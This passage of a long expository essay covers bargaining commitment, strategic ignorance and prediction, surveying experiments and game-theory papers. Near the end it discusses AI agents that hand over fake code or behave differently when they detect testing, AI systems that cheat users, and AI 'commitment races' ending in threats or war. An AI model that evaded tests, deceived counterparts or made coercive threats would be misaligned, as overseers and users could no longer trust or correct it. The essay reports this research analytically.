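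A bargainer can also prevent a deal on her own by committing to too extreme a price. If the seller would rather keep the house than sell it for $16,000, the buyer's bet that she won't pay more loses her a purchase that might have gone through at $18,000. To choose the right figure, she has to predict the lowest price he would accept, so even a bargainer who is hard to move needs to predict the other side.

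Commitments are hard to prove, and Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of making them. The devices that work are ones a stranger can check quickly. A police officer who has numbered tickets that he can't erase writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, so that threatening him is pointless. Some lorries carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and the lock. It is harder to convince anyone that a wage demand of $2.07½ is final, because the other side will wonder why it could not be $2.02¼. A principle that produces that figure, such as profit sharing, makes the demand more convincing, but any ambiguity in the principle lets the other side argue that the commitment doesn't apply.

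The person on the other end of a bet can also undo it. The house buyer's betting partner collects $5,000 only if she pays more than $16,000, which she doesn't intend to do, so the bet is worth almost nothing to him. The seller can offer him a modest sum to release her and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. The partner does better to take the money, and the buyer loses her commitment. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that the seller could not afford to track them all down. In a footnote he imagined firms that specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

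### Proposers who did not know what they were offering

A bargainer can also be ignorant of what a deal is worth to the other side. In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) tested whether this helps, with 592 participants in Cologne. Each pair played once. The proposer chose between option A, which paid him €6, and option B, which paid him €4. Depending on chance, the responder got either €1 from A and €5 from B, or €5 from A and €1 from B. She always knew which applied, and if she refused, both got nothing.

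The first case is the interesting one, because the option that pays the proposer more leaves the responder with only €1. In one group, proposers knew which case they were in. In a second, they did not, and the responder knew this. In a third, proposers could find out at no cost, and the responder learned whether they had chosen to. In a fourth, an attempt to find out succeeded only half the time, so a responder who met an ignorant proposer could not tell whether he had tried. In the last, the responder did not learn whether the proposer had looked.

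The table covers the case in which option A gave the responder €1. The last column is the acceptance rate multiplied by the proposer's €6. He could get €4 for certain by offering option B instead, since every responder in this case was willing to accept it.

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Would accept €1 | His average take from offering it |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters had told him her payoffs | 11 of 16 (69%) | €4.13 |
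| The experimenters had kept him ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) | €5.63 |
| He chose to look | 14 of 35 (40%) | €2.40 |
| He chose not to look | 7 of 12 (58%) | €3.50 |
| He tried to look and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) | €2.40 |
| He was ignorant, perhaps by accident | 21 of 31 (68%) | €4.06 |
| Nothing | 8 of 16 (50%) | €3.00 |

Proposers who were kept ignorant of the payoffs clearly benefited. Nearly all of them offered option A, and they earned an average of €5.69 over both cases, against €5.19 for proposers who knew the payoffs. The evidence on acceptance is weaker than it looks, because the gap between 69% and 94% is a difference of only four responders. Conrads and Irlenbusch report a p-value of 0.077 for this gap, which misses the usual 5% standard even on a test for a difference in only one direction.

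Choosing not to know helped proposers less. When the responder could see the proposer's choice, the gap between 40% and 58% was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in earnings. When she could not be sure that his ignorance was deliberate, the gap was wider (40% against 68%, p = 0.082), and ignorant proposers earned €5.20, while those who had managed to look earned €4.83. Conrads and Irlenbusch conclude that strategic ignorance tends to help the proposer, especially when the responder cannot tell whether it is deliberate.

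That conclusion needs qualifying because the fair option gave the proposer €4. A proposer who refused to look and offered option A did better than one who looked and made the same offer, but little or no better than one who looked and switched to option B. Deliberate ignorance mostly reduced what a proposer lost by making an unfair offer. In the third group, about a quarter of the proposers who had the choice stayed ignorant, and 12 of those 23 said they would have offered €1 even if they had known. Of the 35 who looked and found themselves in this case, only three offered €1. One ignorant proposer explained that he wanted an excuse.

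The proposers disagreed about whether ignorance would work as an excuse. Of the 23 who stayed ignorant, 19 expected a responder to accept €1 from someone who had not looked, but only 10 expected her to accept it from someone who had. The proposers who looked tended to believe the reverse.

This is probably not Schelling's mechanism. The responder in the experiment moves last, and if she cared only about money, she would accept €1 whatever the proposer knew. His ignorance helps him because she is less inclined to punish him for an outcome she can attribute to chance. In Schelling's examples, even a party with no feelings about the matter has to give way to an opponent who cannot back down.

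The experiment gives some support to the suspicion that people will accept less from a stranger than from a predictor who has studied them. Responders were less willing to accept €1 from a proposer who had chosen to look up what the offer was worth to them (40%) than from one who had that information without asking for it (69%). The difference passes a one-sided test at the 5% level when the third and fourth groups are combined. But none of these proposers knew whether the responder would accept the offer.

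Other kinds of ignorance hurt the bargainer. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe a 1982 experiment in which Roth and Murnighan found that negotiators offered less to opponents who did not know how much money was at stake. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* similarly reports that divisions were more unequal when one side did not know the size of the sum, and most unequal when neither did. Responders cannot punish an unfair offer if they cannot tell that it is unfair. In *Deliberately ignoring unfairness*, an ultimatum experiment with 1,370 participants, 53% chose not to find out whether the offer they had received was unfair. They rejected 6% of the unfair offers, while those who found out rejected 39%. A proposer who could predict which responders would choose not to find out could offer them less with little risk of rejection.

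### Refusing to see the other side's move

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a situation closer to that of Schelling's traveller who cannot receive letters. Two players each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands totalled 100 or less, both got what they had asked for, and otherwise both got nothing. Player B first decided whether she would see player A's demand before making her own, and A learned her decision. A then made his demand, and B made hers.

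In theory, player B should refuse to look at A's demand. If A knows that she will see it, he can ask for 99 points and leave her to choose between 1 point and none. If he knows that she won't see it, asking for 99 is useless, because she cannot adjust to it. Both players then have to guess, and an even split is the obvious guess.

The experiment ran for 15 rounds with changing partners. Fewer than 40% of the B players refused to look at first, but more than 85% did so towards the end. Those who refused earned 46.3 points on average, and those who looked earned 31.2. The A players earned about the same either way, 46.1 when B refused and 45.9 when B looked. They asked for more when B was going to look (about 63 points instead of 50), but B players often answered a greedy demand by asking for too much, so neither got anything.

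In a second version, A did not learn whether B had decided to look, and everything else stayed the same. The advantage of not looking disappeared. B players who refused to look earned 21.4 points, against 33.7 for those who looked, and by the later rounds only about one in ten refused. This is the clearest laboratory evidence that ignorance helps only when the other side knows about it. In the first version, knowing that B had not looked discouraged A from making large demands. Without that knowledge, A made them anyway, which hurt the B players who had not looked.

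In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) extended the idea beyond dividing money. They paired participants, showed them two games, and let each decide whether to learn which one they would play. Before playing, each participant found out whether the other had chosen to know. Participants recognised that forgoing free information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their choices fitted what theory predicts for rational players.

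In none of these experiments could a player forecast the other accurately. One player learned from the computer what the other knew or had chosen to know, and had to guess the rest. The proposers in Poulsen and Tan's experiment, who could see a responder's minimum before making an offer, came closest to having a forecast, though they saw a decision she had already made. An accurate forecaster would weaken the B players' defence. Refusing to look stops A from exploiting the way B reacts to his demand, but it does not stop him from predicting the demand she will make without looking. If he could foresee that a cautious player would ask for only 30, he would ask for 70. Her refusal would protect her only if she was also willing to ask for half.

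### How much do people ask for when they can bind themselves?

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 participants in Jena played an ultimatum game over €12. A proposer whose offer failed still got €2. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum, which the computer enforced and showed to the proposer, so he had no reason to doubt it. If both players cared only about money, she should have committed to €10, leaving him the €2 he could get anyway.

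Visible commitment helped the responders, but they got little more than half, and none claimed the five-sixths they could have. Their commitments averaged about €6.40, including those from a version in which both players could commit at the same time, and the most common was an equal split. Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game were much greedier, although they were in the same strategic position because they moved first.

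Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the restraint. A responder who takes almost everything may provoke the proposer into refusing out of spite, as in Schelling's warning about the angry seller. If she leaves him some room, she gives him a reason to be generous.

Stalemates were rare as well. When both players could bind themselves at the same time, proposers and most responders committed to an equal split, although in theory proposers had nothing to gain by committing. In the late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal in both versions with commitment, while the ordinary ultimatum game still produced many refusals. Stalemate remains possible when people are less inclined to settle on half. In a 2024 experiment that Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders committed themselves just as readily when they knew that the proposer had already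 done so. Many also set the penalty for backing down too low to make their commitment credible, although proposers conceded more to those who set it high enough.

The proposers in Jena could see a responder's commitment on a screen, so they did not need to predict it. A proposer who could predict it exactly would have the same information, but the responder would have to trust that he had it. If she committed herself to €6 and he failed to predict it, she could end up with nothing.

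## What happens when the predicted side can choose what will be predicted?

A responder who knows that she faces an exact predictor can commit herself without a machine, a contract or a computer screen. She only has to choose a threshold for accepting offers before he makes his prediction, and then keep to it.

### One predictor, two offers

Suppose an exact predictor in the $100 game offers each of two responders the least she will accept. One will take $1, so he offers her $1 and keeps $99. The other has resolved to refuse anything under $99, so he offers her $99 and keeps $1, because a lower offer would leave him with nothing.

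The table compares him with a proposer who cannot predict anyone and offers everybody $40.

| Responder's threshold | What she gets from the exact predictor | What she gets from the $40 proposer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $40 |
| $40 | $40 | $40 |
| $60 | $60 | $0 |
| $99 | $99 | $0 |

A responder cannot influence the $40 proposer, so a threshold above $40 only loses her the deal. The exact predictor's best offer equals her threshold, so each dollar she adds to it raises his offer by a dollar, until at $100 a deal is worth nothing to him. In the extraction result, her threshold is fixed and he keeps the rest of the $100. The commitment result differs because she chooses the threshold, and she picks the highest number that still gives him a reason to deal.

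Her threshold is a trait if it would be the same whether or not anyone could predict it, like a habit of refusing low offers or a shopper's sense of what coffee is worth, and a chosen policy if she adopted it because of how a predictor would respond. Someone who knows only the number cannot tell which it is.

Better prediction need not favour the predictor. It brings his offer closer to her threshold, which helps him if the threshold is a fixed trait. But if she can choose it, his accuracy makes a high threshold profitable for her. Suppose he reads her threshold correctly with probability a and otherwise offers $40. A threshold of $99 then earns her 99a on average, while a threshold of $40 earns her $40 for certain, so $99 is better for her when a is above about 0.4.

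Most predictors would probably meet both kinds of responder. In the earlier game where half the thresholds are $20 and half are $40, a proposer who cannot tell them apart earns $60 and one who can earns $70. Now suppose that a share s of the responders hear about his ability and switch to $99. He earns $1 from each of them and an average of $70 from the others, or

70 − 69s

This is more than $60 only when s is below about 0.145. If more than about one responder in seven switches, he does worse than he would have if everyone had known that he could not predict them.

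### The paradox of omniscience

In the earlier example, two people dividing $100 could each bind themselves to take $80 or nothing. That game has the same structure as Chicken, where binding oneself corresponds to driving straight and staying free corresponds to swerving. In the table, his payoff comes first.

| | She stays free | She binds herself |
|---|---|---|
| He stays free | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
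| He binds himself | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

Now suppose he can predict her exactly, and she knows it. If he foresees that she will stay free, he binds himself and leaves her $20. If he foresees that she will bind herself, he stays free and takes $20, because he would otherwise get nothing. She therefore binds herself and gets $80 instead of $20. When neither could predict the other, each earned $32 on average and 36% of the deals failed. His ability to predict her prevents failed deals, but it lowers his earnings to $20 and raises hers to $80.

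The political scientist Steven Brams (1983) called this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. A person plays against a superior being who always predicts her choice, and she knows it. Brams looked for the paradox in the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and can rank the four outcomes without ties. He found it in six, including Chicken. In these games the predicted player gets her best outcome and the predictor does worse, and neither player has an option that is best whatever the other does and would have led to that outcome anyway. In two further games the predicted player forces an outcome that is second best for her and worse for the predictor, although both would prefer another outcome that they cannot reach.

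Six games out of 78 is not a measure of how common these situations are, because the 78 games list the possible rankings and not how often each occurs. Any bargain in which each side can insist or give way, with no deal if both insist, has the ranking of Chicken, which is one of the six.

Brams suggests in a note that the superior being's loss may be a price he pays for knowing the future, but that can't be the whole explanation, because he loses nothing if she doesn't know he can predict her. Suppose she takes him for an ordinary opponent and binds herself 60% of the time. He foresees her choice and gets $80 when she stays free and $20 when she binds herself. He averages $44, compared with $32 if he couldn't predict her and $20 if she knew he could.

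Brams also proposed a way out of the paradox, which is to let the players move and countermove after their first choices. Each can then work out where a further move would lead, and the outcome in which both drivers swerve can become stable. Even then, he found six games in which a second form of the paradox survives. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disagrees with him and argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player picks a strategy once and the outcome follows. The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds, because Brams's solution changes the rules by allowing further moves, so it doesn't help a bargainer who gets only one offer and one answer. Jordan concludes that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others.

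The result in Chicken doesn't depend on anything unusual, because the predicted player is a Stackelberg leader whose move the other side sees in advance. However, Brams's chapter appears in *Superior Beings*, a book about God. In the second edition, Brams (2007) calls the book "emphatically not a scientific work" and says that its game theory is nonstandard.

The predicted side's advantage depends on the predictor having something to lose. In Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken*, a popular retelling, a starship crew member challenges an alien who is all-knowing but not immortal. The predicted side can take the surplus, but not what the predictor could get without her. In the $100 game, a proposer who could collect $30 elsewhere would refuse to deal with a responder whose threshold is $99. The highest threshold he would meet is $69, which leaves him $31.

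### When the predictor decides whether to look

Brams's superior being cannot help knowing. An ordinary predictor has to gather data, run a model or hire someone, and might decide not to bother. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analysed that decision mathematically. They had AI agents in mind, since anyone with an agent's source code could run a copy of it and see what it does. In their simulation games, one player can pay a cost, c, to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes a best response. If the other player's choice is b, looking earns the predictor

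(the most he can get against b) − c

Suppose first that c is negative, so someone pays him to look. He always looks, because he does at least as well against every choice she could make and also collects the payment. She knows he will see her choice, so she picks the one to which his best response is best for her. The predicted player is therefore the leader, which is the first part of their Proposition 7. In the $100 game, she sets her threshold at $99. In the second part, looking costs more than the difference between the best outcome he could ever reach and the amount he can guarantee himself, so he never looks, and the game is the same as it was without prediction.

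The responder's position is weaker when the proposer can look at her threshold for free but isn't paid to do so. Suppose everyone expects an offer of $40. The proposer makes it without looking, and the responder's threshold is $40. If she raised it to $99, he wouldn't notice, and she would have to refuse his $40. He has no reason to look, because he already knows what he would find. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which nobody randomises still holds in this way when the option to look is added, whether looking is free or has a cost. To gain from choosing her threshold, a responder therefore has to be confident that the proposer will check it, not just that he could.

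Chicken shows how much the comparison depends on what would have happened otherwise. A predictor who is paid to look loses any chance of the outcome in which he insists and she gives way. He is also worse off than in the equilibrium in which both sides randomise. A driver who swerves against a randomising opponent sometimes finds that the other has swerved too, so he always does better on average than one who is certain to be the only one swerving. In the $100 version, he averages $32 rather than $20. Kovařík and colleagues say that being paid to look can be bad, neutral or even good for the predictor, because in games of this type the randomising equilibrium is worse for both sides than either of the others. That isn't true of Chicken, but it is true of Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. If meeting is worth 2 to the one who gets the preferred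 place and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth 0, randomising earns each of them two-thirds, so a predictor who has to follow her to her favourite place gains.

### Games in which only one side gains

In some games, the predicted side gains nothing by choosing what will be predicted. Kovařík and colleagues describe one in which two players each pick a whole number from 1 to N. The predicted player loses 1 if the numbers match and gains 1 if they don't. With ten numbers and no prediction, she wins nine rounds out of ten and averages 0.8 a round. Against someone who can predict her number, she loses every time, whichever number she picks.

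Their Proposition 22 extends this to every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Whatever looking costs, the predictor does at least as well as he would without the ability, because he can always ignore it and play as before. The predicted player does no better, because she can gain only if he loses. Bargaining is different because a refusal destroys something that both sides want. The $99 responder has leverage over the predictor only because he also loses when the deal fails.

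The reverse happens in their commitment game, where the predictor loses and the predicted player gains. He chooses a row and she chooses a column, and his payoff is again listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, she chooses L because it gives her more than R against either row (3 instead of 2, and 1 instead of 0). He works this out and chooses D, so he gets 2 and she gets 1.

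With prediction, she has to consider how he will respond to each column. If he sees L, he chooses D, and she gets 1. If he sees R, he chooses U, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 2. So she chooses R, and his payoff falls from 2 to 1. When looking is free, the old equilibrium still exists, but it no longer holds up if players make occasional mistakes. If someone pays him to look, the old equilibrium disappears. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that the power to predict can hurt the person who has it, even when using it is free and voluntary.

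When nobody can see the predicted player's choice, having option L leaves her worse off. Without L, the other player would choose U and she would get 2 instead of 1. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* makes the general point that an extra option can hurt a player, even if it is her better choice whatever the other side does, because the other side expects her to take it. Schelling's house buyer used a bet to make her tempting option, paying more, unattractive. With an exact predictor, the predicted player doesn't need such a bet, because she can show him that she is passing up L.

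### Games in which both gain or both lose

The predicted side can also commit to being generous. In the main example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is deciding whether to let an AI system from the company Bobble manage them. If the system is honest, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes all $150,000. Alice can't tell which to expect, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains.

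Bobble then shares enough of the code for Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to test whether the system will cheat. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing. Testing earns her an average of $16,250, which is $25,000 in the 93% of cases where the system is honest, minus the fee. Trusting without testing earns her the same, because a 7% chance of losing $100,000 costs her $7,000 on average. Bobble gets $25,000 from honesty and the same on average from cheating, which has a one-in-six chance of earning $150,000. Both sides are better off than when Alice walked away, although the old equilibrium, in which she doesn't test, still exists.

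If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would still use it five times out of six, because that rate removes Bobble's temptation to cheat, and the temptation doesn't depend on her costs. But Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose both players would be better off if the predicted side could bind itself than they are in any equilibrium without prediction. Then, except in some games with ties, prediction that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium in which both are better off.

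In their password example, by contrast, the ability to predict hurts both sides. One partner proposes a business that will be worth 100 to each. If the second partner agrees, she locks up the profits with a four-letter password. The first can leave the money alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess would give him 200 and her −10, and a wrong one would send him to prison, at a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and the business succeeds. If he could predict her choice, he would take the money. She would foresee this and refuse the partnership, and both would lose the 100.

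Choosing a policy doesn't help her here, because every password is equally bad once he knows it. She needed a choice he couldn't foresee, and he would also have been better off unable to foresee it.

### Knowing only the odds

All these games assume that the predictor learns the other side's actual choice, even when it depends on a coin toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors for him, and the robot picks each option a third of the time using a random number generator that nobody can predict. His opponent can analyse the robot but will learn only that all three options are equally likely, which doesn't help in choosing a move.

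In their version of the trust game, the robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000, which will earn $20,000 for each side if the robot is honest. If it isn't, it keeps the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to find out how often the robot is honest, but not what it will do this time. If it is honest with probability p, the loan earns her, in thousands of dollars,

20p − 100(1 − p)

Alice expects to profit from lending as long as p, the probability that the robot is honest, is more than five-sixths, or about 83%. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that is always honest, since she would still lend at 99%. At 85%, her expected profit would just cover the $2,000 she pays to look at the robot. But she has already spent that money when she decides about the loan, so Bob can go down to about 83%, where she only just prefers lending to walking away. Foreseeing this, she doesn't pay to look. Bob then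 has no reason to send an honest robot, so she doesn't lend, and the gains that exact prediction made possible are lost.

Their Theorem 5.1 extends this to games in which the predicted player sees the predictor's move before making her own, so she can plan a separate response to each of his moves. She makes all but one of his moves as bad for him as she can, then makes the remaining one gradually worse until it gives him no more than he could guarantee himself whatever she did. He then has no reason to pay for a prediction, so the ability to buy one cannot produce an equilibrium that is better for both sides than those they already had.

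The theorem does not apply directly to the ultimatum game, because it rules out responses that hurt both players, as refusing an offer does. The responder who demands $99 does much the same thing more crudely, since she leaves the proposer $1 more than his guaranteed minimum of nothing. If looking costs him $5, he won't pay it to deal with someone he expects to demand $99, and if he doesn't look, her threshold has no effect on his offer. She would do better to promise a lower threshold, say $90, that leaves him enough to cover the fee. But once he has paid, he would meet a threshold of $99 as readily as one of $90, so he has little reason to believe her.

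A predictor with a better fallback can escape this squeeze. In another version of the game, Alice can also trust the robot partially, which earns each side $10,000 if it is honest and loses her $25,000 if it isn't. If the robot is less than about 88% honest, she prefers partial trust to full trust, and Bob earns less. So he makes it about 88% honest, and Alice makes nearly $6,000 on average before paying for the prediction. If the prediction is cheap enough, there is again an equilibrium in which both sides profit. Partial trust helps Alice the way a rival proposer helps a responder, because Bob has to offer her a deal at least as good.

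Kovařík and colleagues show that when cooperation depends on privacy, both players can do better if the prediction gives only the odds of each choice, not the exact choice. In the password example, if the second partner picks her password at random and her partner can learn only that she did, the business is safe again.

### Can a predictor read a policy?

The analysis so far assumes that the other side can read the predicted side's policy. *Why do people cooperate?*, by the economist Ken Binmore (2006), rejects that assumption for humans and criticizes two arguments that rely on it. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person would become someone who cooperates with others of the same kind, and would make this disposition public. The economist Robert Frank argued that evolution gave people involuntary signs, such as facial expressions, that reveal their dispositions. Binmore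 says that game theorists call the idea that dispositions are visible the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He points out that Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it, and that newspapers are full of stories of successful deceit.

If Binmore is right, a responder who has truly settled on $99 looks the same to the proposer as one who only claims to have. A proposer who believed both would pay bluffers. If he believes neither, he offers each $40, which the bluffer accepts and the other responder rejects.

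*Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd 2009) gives an evolutionary reason to expect visible signs of a person's strategy to become unreliable. Suppose every conditional cooperator had a green beard. Anyone who grew a green beard without cooperating would benefit from others' cooperation without giving any in return, and such people would multiply until the beard no longer identified cooperators. The same would happen to a visible sign of stubbornness.

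This argument is strong against signs but weaker against prediction of behaviour. A predictor who has learned how a person responds to low offers doesn't need a sign such as a beard, and an exact predictor would offer the bluffer $1. Successful deceit shows that people often predict each other badly, but not that they always will. Wärneryd himself mentions evidence from the psychologist Paul Ekman that people find it hard to lie without their faces giving them away. The predicted side also doesn't need to be fully transparent, since a threshold of $99 beats one of $40 when the proposer reads thresholds correctly a little over 40% of the time.

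Computer programs are better candidates for transparency than people are. By Wärneryd's account, Binmore was among those who introduced the study of games between programs that read each other's descriptions before they play. But his worry about deceit also applies to programs, as Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge. The other party might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it. A program might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently when the deal is real. Kovařík and colleagues think this last problem will get harder to avoid as AI agents become more capable.

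Wärneryd proves that two players with at least two possible actions each cannot both observe the other's complete strategy and be free to respond to it in any way they like. Given any list of such strategies, one can build a new strategy that responds to each listed strategy differently from how that strategy responds to itself. The new strategy differs from every strategy on the list, so no list can be complete. One-way prediction avoids this problem because the responder's threshold depends only on the proposer's offer, not on how he arrived at it. If she could also read his policy and base her own on it, the two could not be perfectly transparent to each other. Wärneryd shows that a coarser view, in which each player learns only the broad class of the other's strategy, is consistent and can still support cooperation.

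### Would she really refuse $98?

Responders may also be unable to keep to such a policy. If the $99 responder receives an offer of $98, refusing it looks irrational, for the same reason that the textbook answer rules out a threshold of $60.

Philosophers know this difficulty from Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed one if he has predicted that the player will take only the closed box. He fills the boxes before she chooses, so whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking it alone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that if she can commit before the prediction to taking only the closed box, it is uncontroversial that she should. Philosophers disagree about what she should do if she hasn't committed.

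The essay *Desirable dispositions and rational actions* distinguishes between which disposition it is good to have and which action is rational when the moment comes. On this view, a responder could be glad to be the kind of person who refuses $98 and still make a mistake by refusing it. A commenter replied that actions always come from dispositions, so a player who takes both boxes must already have been disposed to do so, and the predictor would have detected that disposition.

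This reply is persuasive when the predictor is exact. If a responder would give in at $98, the predictor knows that her threshold isn't $99. She would presumably give in at $97 for the same reason, and so on down to $1, so he will offer $1. A responder who really would refuse anything less than $99 is offered $99, so she never has to refuse.

If the predictor reads her threshold correctly 95% of the time and offers $40 otherwise, she earns about $94 on average, but in one game out of twenty she has to turn down $40. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One has become a person who always carries out his threats, and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming a person who always ignores threats. Then, in a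 momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's theory implied that it would be rational to ignore the threat and die. Parfit says Gauthier once accepted that conclusion but later revised his view.

A $99 responder risks only money, and the odds are in her favour. She can treat the occasional loss of $40 as the cost of a policy that pays well overall. This defence holds if she adopted the policy knowing the risk and the predictor rarely errs.

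This result also relies on the predictor settling for $1. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a predictor always makes his best response to what he sees, and they acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that Gauthier's theory has a similar limit because its reasoning works only for a single rational actor entering a population of rule-followers. The exact predictor in the $100 game is such a rule-follower, since he offers the responder's threshold whenever that leaves him at least a dollar. If he could adopt a policy of his own, such as never offering more than $50 whatever he foresees, a responder with a threshold of $99 would get nothing.

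## Who commits first when each side can reason about the other?

The exact predictor ends up with $1 because he only responds to the responder's threshold. Suppose that, before he looks at her threshold, he sets a machine of his own to offer $1 whatever he foresees, and lets her see it. Then she has to respond to his commitment. If she cares only about money, she takes the dollar, because refusing would get her nothing and could no longer change his offer.

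Each side can now either hold out for $99 or yield and take whatever the other leaves. We assume that they split the money equally if both yield. His payoff is listed first.

| | She yields | She holds out |
|---|---|---|
| He yields | $50, $50 | $1, $99 |
| He holds out | $99, $1 | $0, $0 |

This is Chicken again, with bigger demands than the $80 in the earlier example. Bigger demands make the game worse for both players when neither can tell what the other has done. If holding out means demanding d dollars, where d is between 50 and 100, each side in the randomising equilibrium holds out with probability

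(d − 50)/50

and earns d(100 − d)/50 on average.

| Demand when holding out | How often each side holds out | Deals that fail | Average take for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48 |
| $80 | 60% | 36% | $32 |
| $99 | 98% | 96% | $1.98 |

A side that sees or predicts that the other is holding out does better to yield, which prevents the failures that occur when both hold out. The winner is therefore the side whose commitment is already fixed when the other reasons about it.

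Predicting her threshold more accurately doesn't help him win this contest. If he predicts that she will reject anything below $99, binding himself to offer $1 leaves him with nothing. He could instead predict what she would do if she learned that he had already bound himself. If she would give in, he binds himself and keeps $99. But if she knows he will reason this way, her best policy is to refuse even then, and his best policy in return is to bind himself anyway. In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a reader followed the same loop in Chicken, starting from a program called HawkBot that never gives way. If people give way to HawkBot, everyone has a reason to become HawkBot, but if they stand firm, they crash. The reader concluded that neither response could be right.

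### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, named this contest the commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before it learns how the other is bound. Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, thinks the danger arises among agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected results of their actions and ignore history, including whether somebody put them in their present position on purpose. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves. In this sense, the textbook proposer who offers $1 is a bully, and the responder who takes it is a coward.

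When Schelling's bargainers raced to say "cross my heart", whoever said it first won. When each side can reason about the other, whoever commits first still wins, but the order depends on whose decision takes the other's into account rather than on who acts earlier. Kokotajlo describes agents that learn about each other, each on its own timeline, and give way to every commitment they have learned about so far. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast on Monday and the responder settles on $99 on Friday. She decided without considering his forecast, which already took her decision into account, so in this sense she committed first.

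Thinking for longer can cost a bargainer money. Suppose two AI systems expect to meet, and each must decide how long to reason before it fixes a policy. The longer each one reasons, the more it learns about the world, eventually including what the other will do. A system that works out that the other will hold out for $99 can do no better than take $1. If it had fixed its own demand earlier, the other system would have faced that choice.

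Both therefore have a reason to stop early, although both would gain from waiting. Kokotajlo compares this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot grow or end the game by taking the larger share. They do best together if they let the pot grow, but each does better by stopping just before the other.

Early commitments can clash because both sides demand too much, but they can also clash when neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently, and they go to war when they meet years later. One thinks that nobody should ask for more than they would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it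 could have hoped for.

In the $100 game, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both recommend $50 each. But suppose one side can use no more than $50. The Nash solution is still $50 each, because that division gives the largest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which is $100 for one and $50 for the other, so they get two-thirds of those amounts, $66.67 and $33.33. If each side has bound itself to the rule that favours it, they demand $66.67 and $50, a total of $116.67, and each can sincerely regard the other as the bully.

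One objection is that an intelligent system would see this coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that systems face pressure to commit early, before they have become wise, so they may make their worst choices while they still know little. Another objection is that people seldom carry out brutal threats or fight ruinous wars over them. He replies that software could make a devastating commitment by changing its own code, while people can rarely summon lifelong resolve at will. Software could also prove its commitment more easily, and some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but couldn't bind herself to do it.

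These arguments show that a race could happen, but not that one is likely. Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and wrote that he wasn't certain the problem was a big one, though in 2020 he added that he considered it one of the most important things to think about. The argument also depends on how closely real AI systems resemble his consequentialists. People who refuse insulting offers don't resemble them much, and a system trained on human behaviour might not either.

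### A reasoner who foresees too much

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever the closed box holds. The case for taking only the closed box is that players who do so usually find $1 million in it. If the predictor is right with probability p, players who take only the closed box average p million dollars, while those who take both average (1 − p) million dollars plus $1,000. By these averages, taking one box is better whenever p is above 0.5005.

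*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* offers a different argument for taking one box. A predictor who is reliable about people would probably have to simulate most of the player's brain, so the player can't be sure that she is the real person and not the simulation. If she is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to fill the box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Suppose r is the chance that she is the simulation. Leaving the $1,000 is better when

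1,000,000r > 1,000(1 − r)

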